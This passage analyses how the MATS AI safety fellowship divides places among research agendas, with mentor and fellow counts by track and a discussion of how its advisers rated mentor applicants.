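MATS does not appear to have published the share it achieved in summer 2024. On its page for that cohort, MATS reports at least four governance mentors and a mix of technical research, but gives no percentages. Before the program began, one mentor counted 11 of the 39 mentors as working on mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 the previous winter. That would be a fall from about 35% to 28%, but among mentors rather than fellows.

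The 23% in winter 2024–25 was about half the share of a year earlier. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and a single mentor can change the share a lot. Nanda's ten fellows made up 16% of the winter 2023–24 cohort. Still, the decline is large and in the direction MATS intended, so at least some of it was probably deliberate.

It is harder to tell what has happened since. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors in the summer 2025 cohort but doesn't divide them by agenda. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows which broad tracks people selected when they first applied. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had selected the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 computing infrastructure. People could select several tracks, so these numbers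 don't show what each person went on to study.

The empirical track is also too broad to show how MATS divides places among alignment agendas. MATS defines the track by its methods, and it includes interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations. Interpretability's share of the cohort could have returned to 44% or fallen to 10% without changing the track figures. In autumn 2026, MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organizations, which broadens the program but doesn't show how it divides places among those agendas either.

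One critic of the winter 2023–24 portfolio wrote in 2025 that MATS's later move away from interpretability had raised their opinion of the program "a fair amount", although they didn't know exactly how the move had come about. Someone who thinks interpretability is the most promising field could reasonably see the same move as a mistake.

The rebalancing may also have steered more people. Interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants for summer 2024, but it had fewer places, so some people who would have chosen it presumably joined a control or evaluations stream instead.

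### How advisers helped choose the mentors

MATS can change its portfolio only if more mentors apply than it needs. In summer 2023, it turned away only about two of the people who expressed interest in mentoring. By winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor, and together they wanted nearly three times as many fellows as MATS had places for.

According to *MATS Mentor Selection*, MATS listed about 100 potential advisers and invited about 30, twelve of whom rated the mentor applicants. Advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas they knew, and could also suggest how many fellows an applicant should have. They could state how confident they were and had to declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant received ratings from four advisers.

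MATS usually accepted mentor applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher, and added some rated between 5 and 7 for variety. It paid special attention to advisers who specialized in neglected subjects. It also made exceptions, such as accepting a late applicant because they were very prominent in the field. It took 77 fellows.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
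|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability accounted for 28% of applicants, 18% of mentors and 23% of fellows. Oversight and control gained the most, reaching 31% of fellows. "Agency" covered several smaller agendas, including agent foundations and research on cooperation between AI systems.

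The effective number of tracks was 4.8 among the people who applied to mentor and 4.4 among the fellows. By this measure, selection made the cohort slightly less varied than the applicants, because it replaced an emphasis on interpretability with one on oversight and control. The cohort was still more varied than the previous year's, which had an effective number of about 3.7, calculated from somewhat different categories. The tracks are broad, so these numbers may overstate or understate the variety in either cohort.

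### Can advisers from the field correct its preferences?

MATS at first published the advisers' fields and types of employer but not their names. A commenter objected that this gave outsiders almost no way to judge the process. An outsider who knows only that an adviser is interested in AI control, for example, can't tell much about that person's judgment. MATS replied that advisers would give more honest ratings if they didn't have to fear public pressure, and compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review. The commenter answered that scientific review was mostly not anonymous in the past, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named.

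MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers who gave ratings, while the other two asked to remain anonymous. Those named included Nanda, Perez and Lee Sharkey, who had all been MATS mentors. MATS ignored any ratings that advisers gave themselves, but an adviser can also favor people who share his view of the problem. Outsiders can now look for signs of this among the named advisers, but they still can't see who gave which rating.

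Half of the advisers worked on some kind of interpretability, yet that track had the lowest acceptance rate, so they don't seem to have simply promoted their own subjects. They may have been strict because they knew the subject well. Or MATS, which had already decided it had too much interpretability, may have used its discretion over ratings between 5 and 7 to choose other fields. Average ratings by track would help to distinguish these explanations, but MATS hasn't published them.

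A new approach has a more serious problem, because the advisers may include no specialist in it. Suppose one adviser rates an unusual proposal 9 and three others rate it 3. The average, 4.5, is below the range from which MATS normally picks mentors for variety. A familiar proposal that all four rate 7 gets in. MATS can give extra weight to a specialist's rating when it recognizes a subject as neglected, but only one of the twelve advisers worked on agent foundations, and an agenda that nobody has pursued before has no specialists. A program that wanted such agendas could reserve a few places for proposals on which the advisers strongly disagree.

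For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisers and added five, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had taken part in Refine, and two earlier mentors who worked on cooperation between AI systems. This widened the range of views within AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) goes further and recommends requiring advisory boards to include people from different disciplines. It says existing fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's "methodological insularity". It adds that researchers from elite universities and major laboratories often share a preference for technical and quantitative work and neglect interviews, participatory research and similar methods.

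MATS chose its original advisers for their experience in the community concerned with existential risks from AI. They can tell MATS if an established field such as interpretability has too many places, but they are less likely to notice a discipline the community has never taken seriously. An anthropologist might notice one, but might be unable to judge whether a proposal would reduce the risks MATS cares about. MATS could ask both, since its advisers already rate mainly the applicants they understand. It would also have to look for mentors in overlooked disciplines, because advisers can rate only the people who apply.
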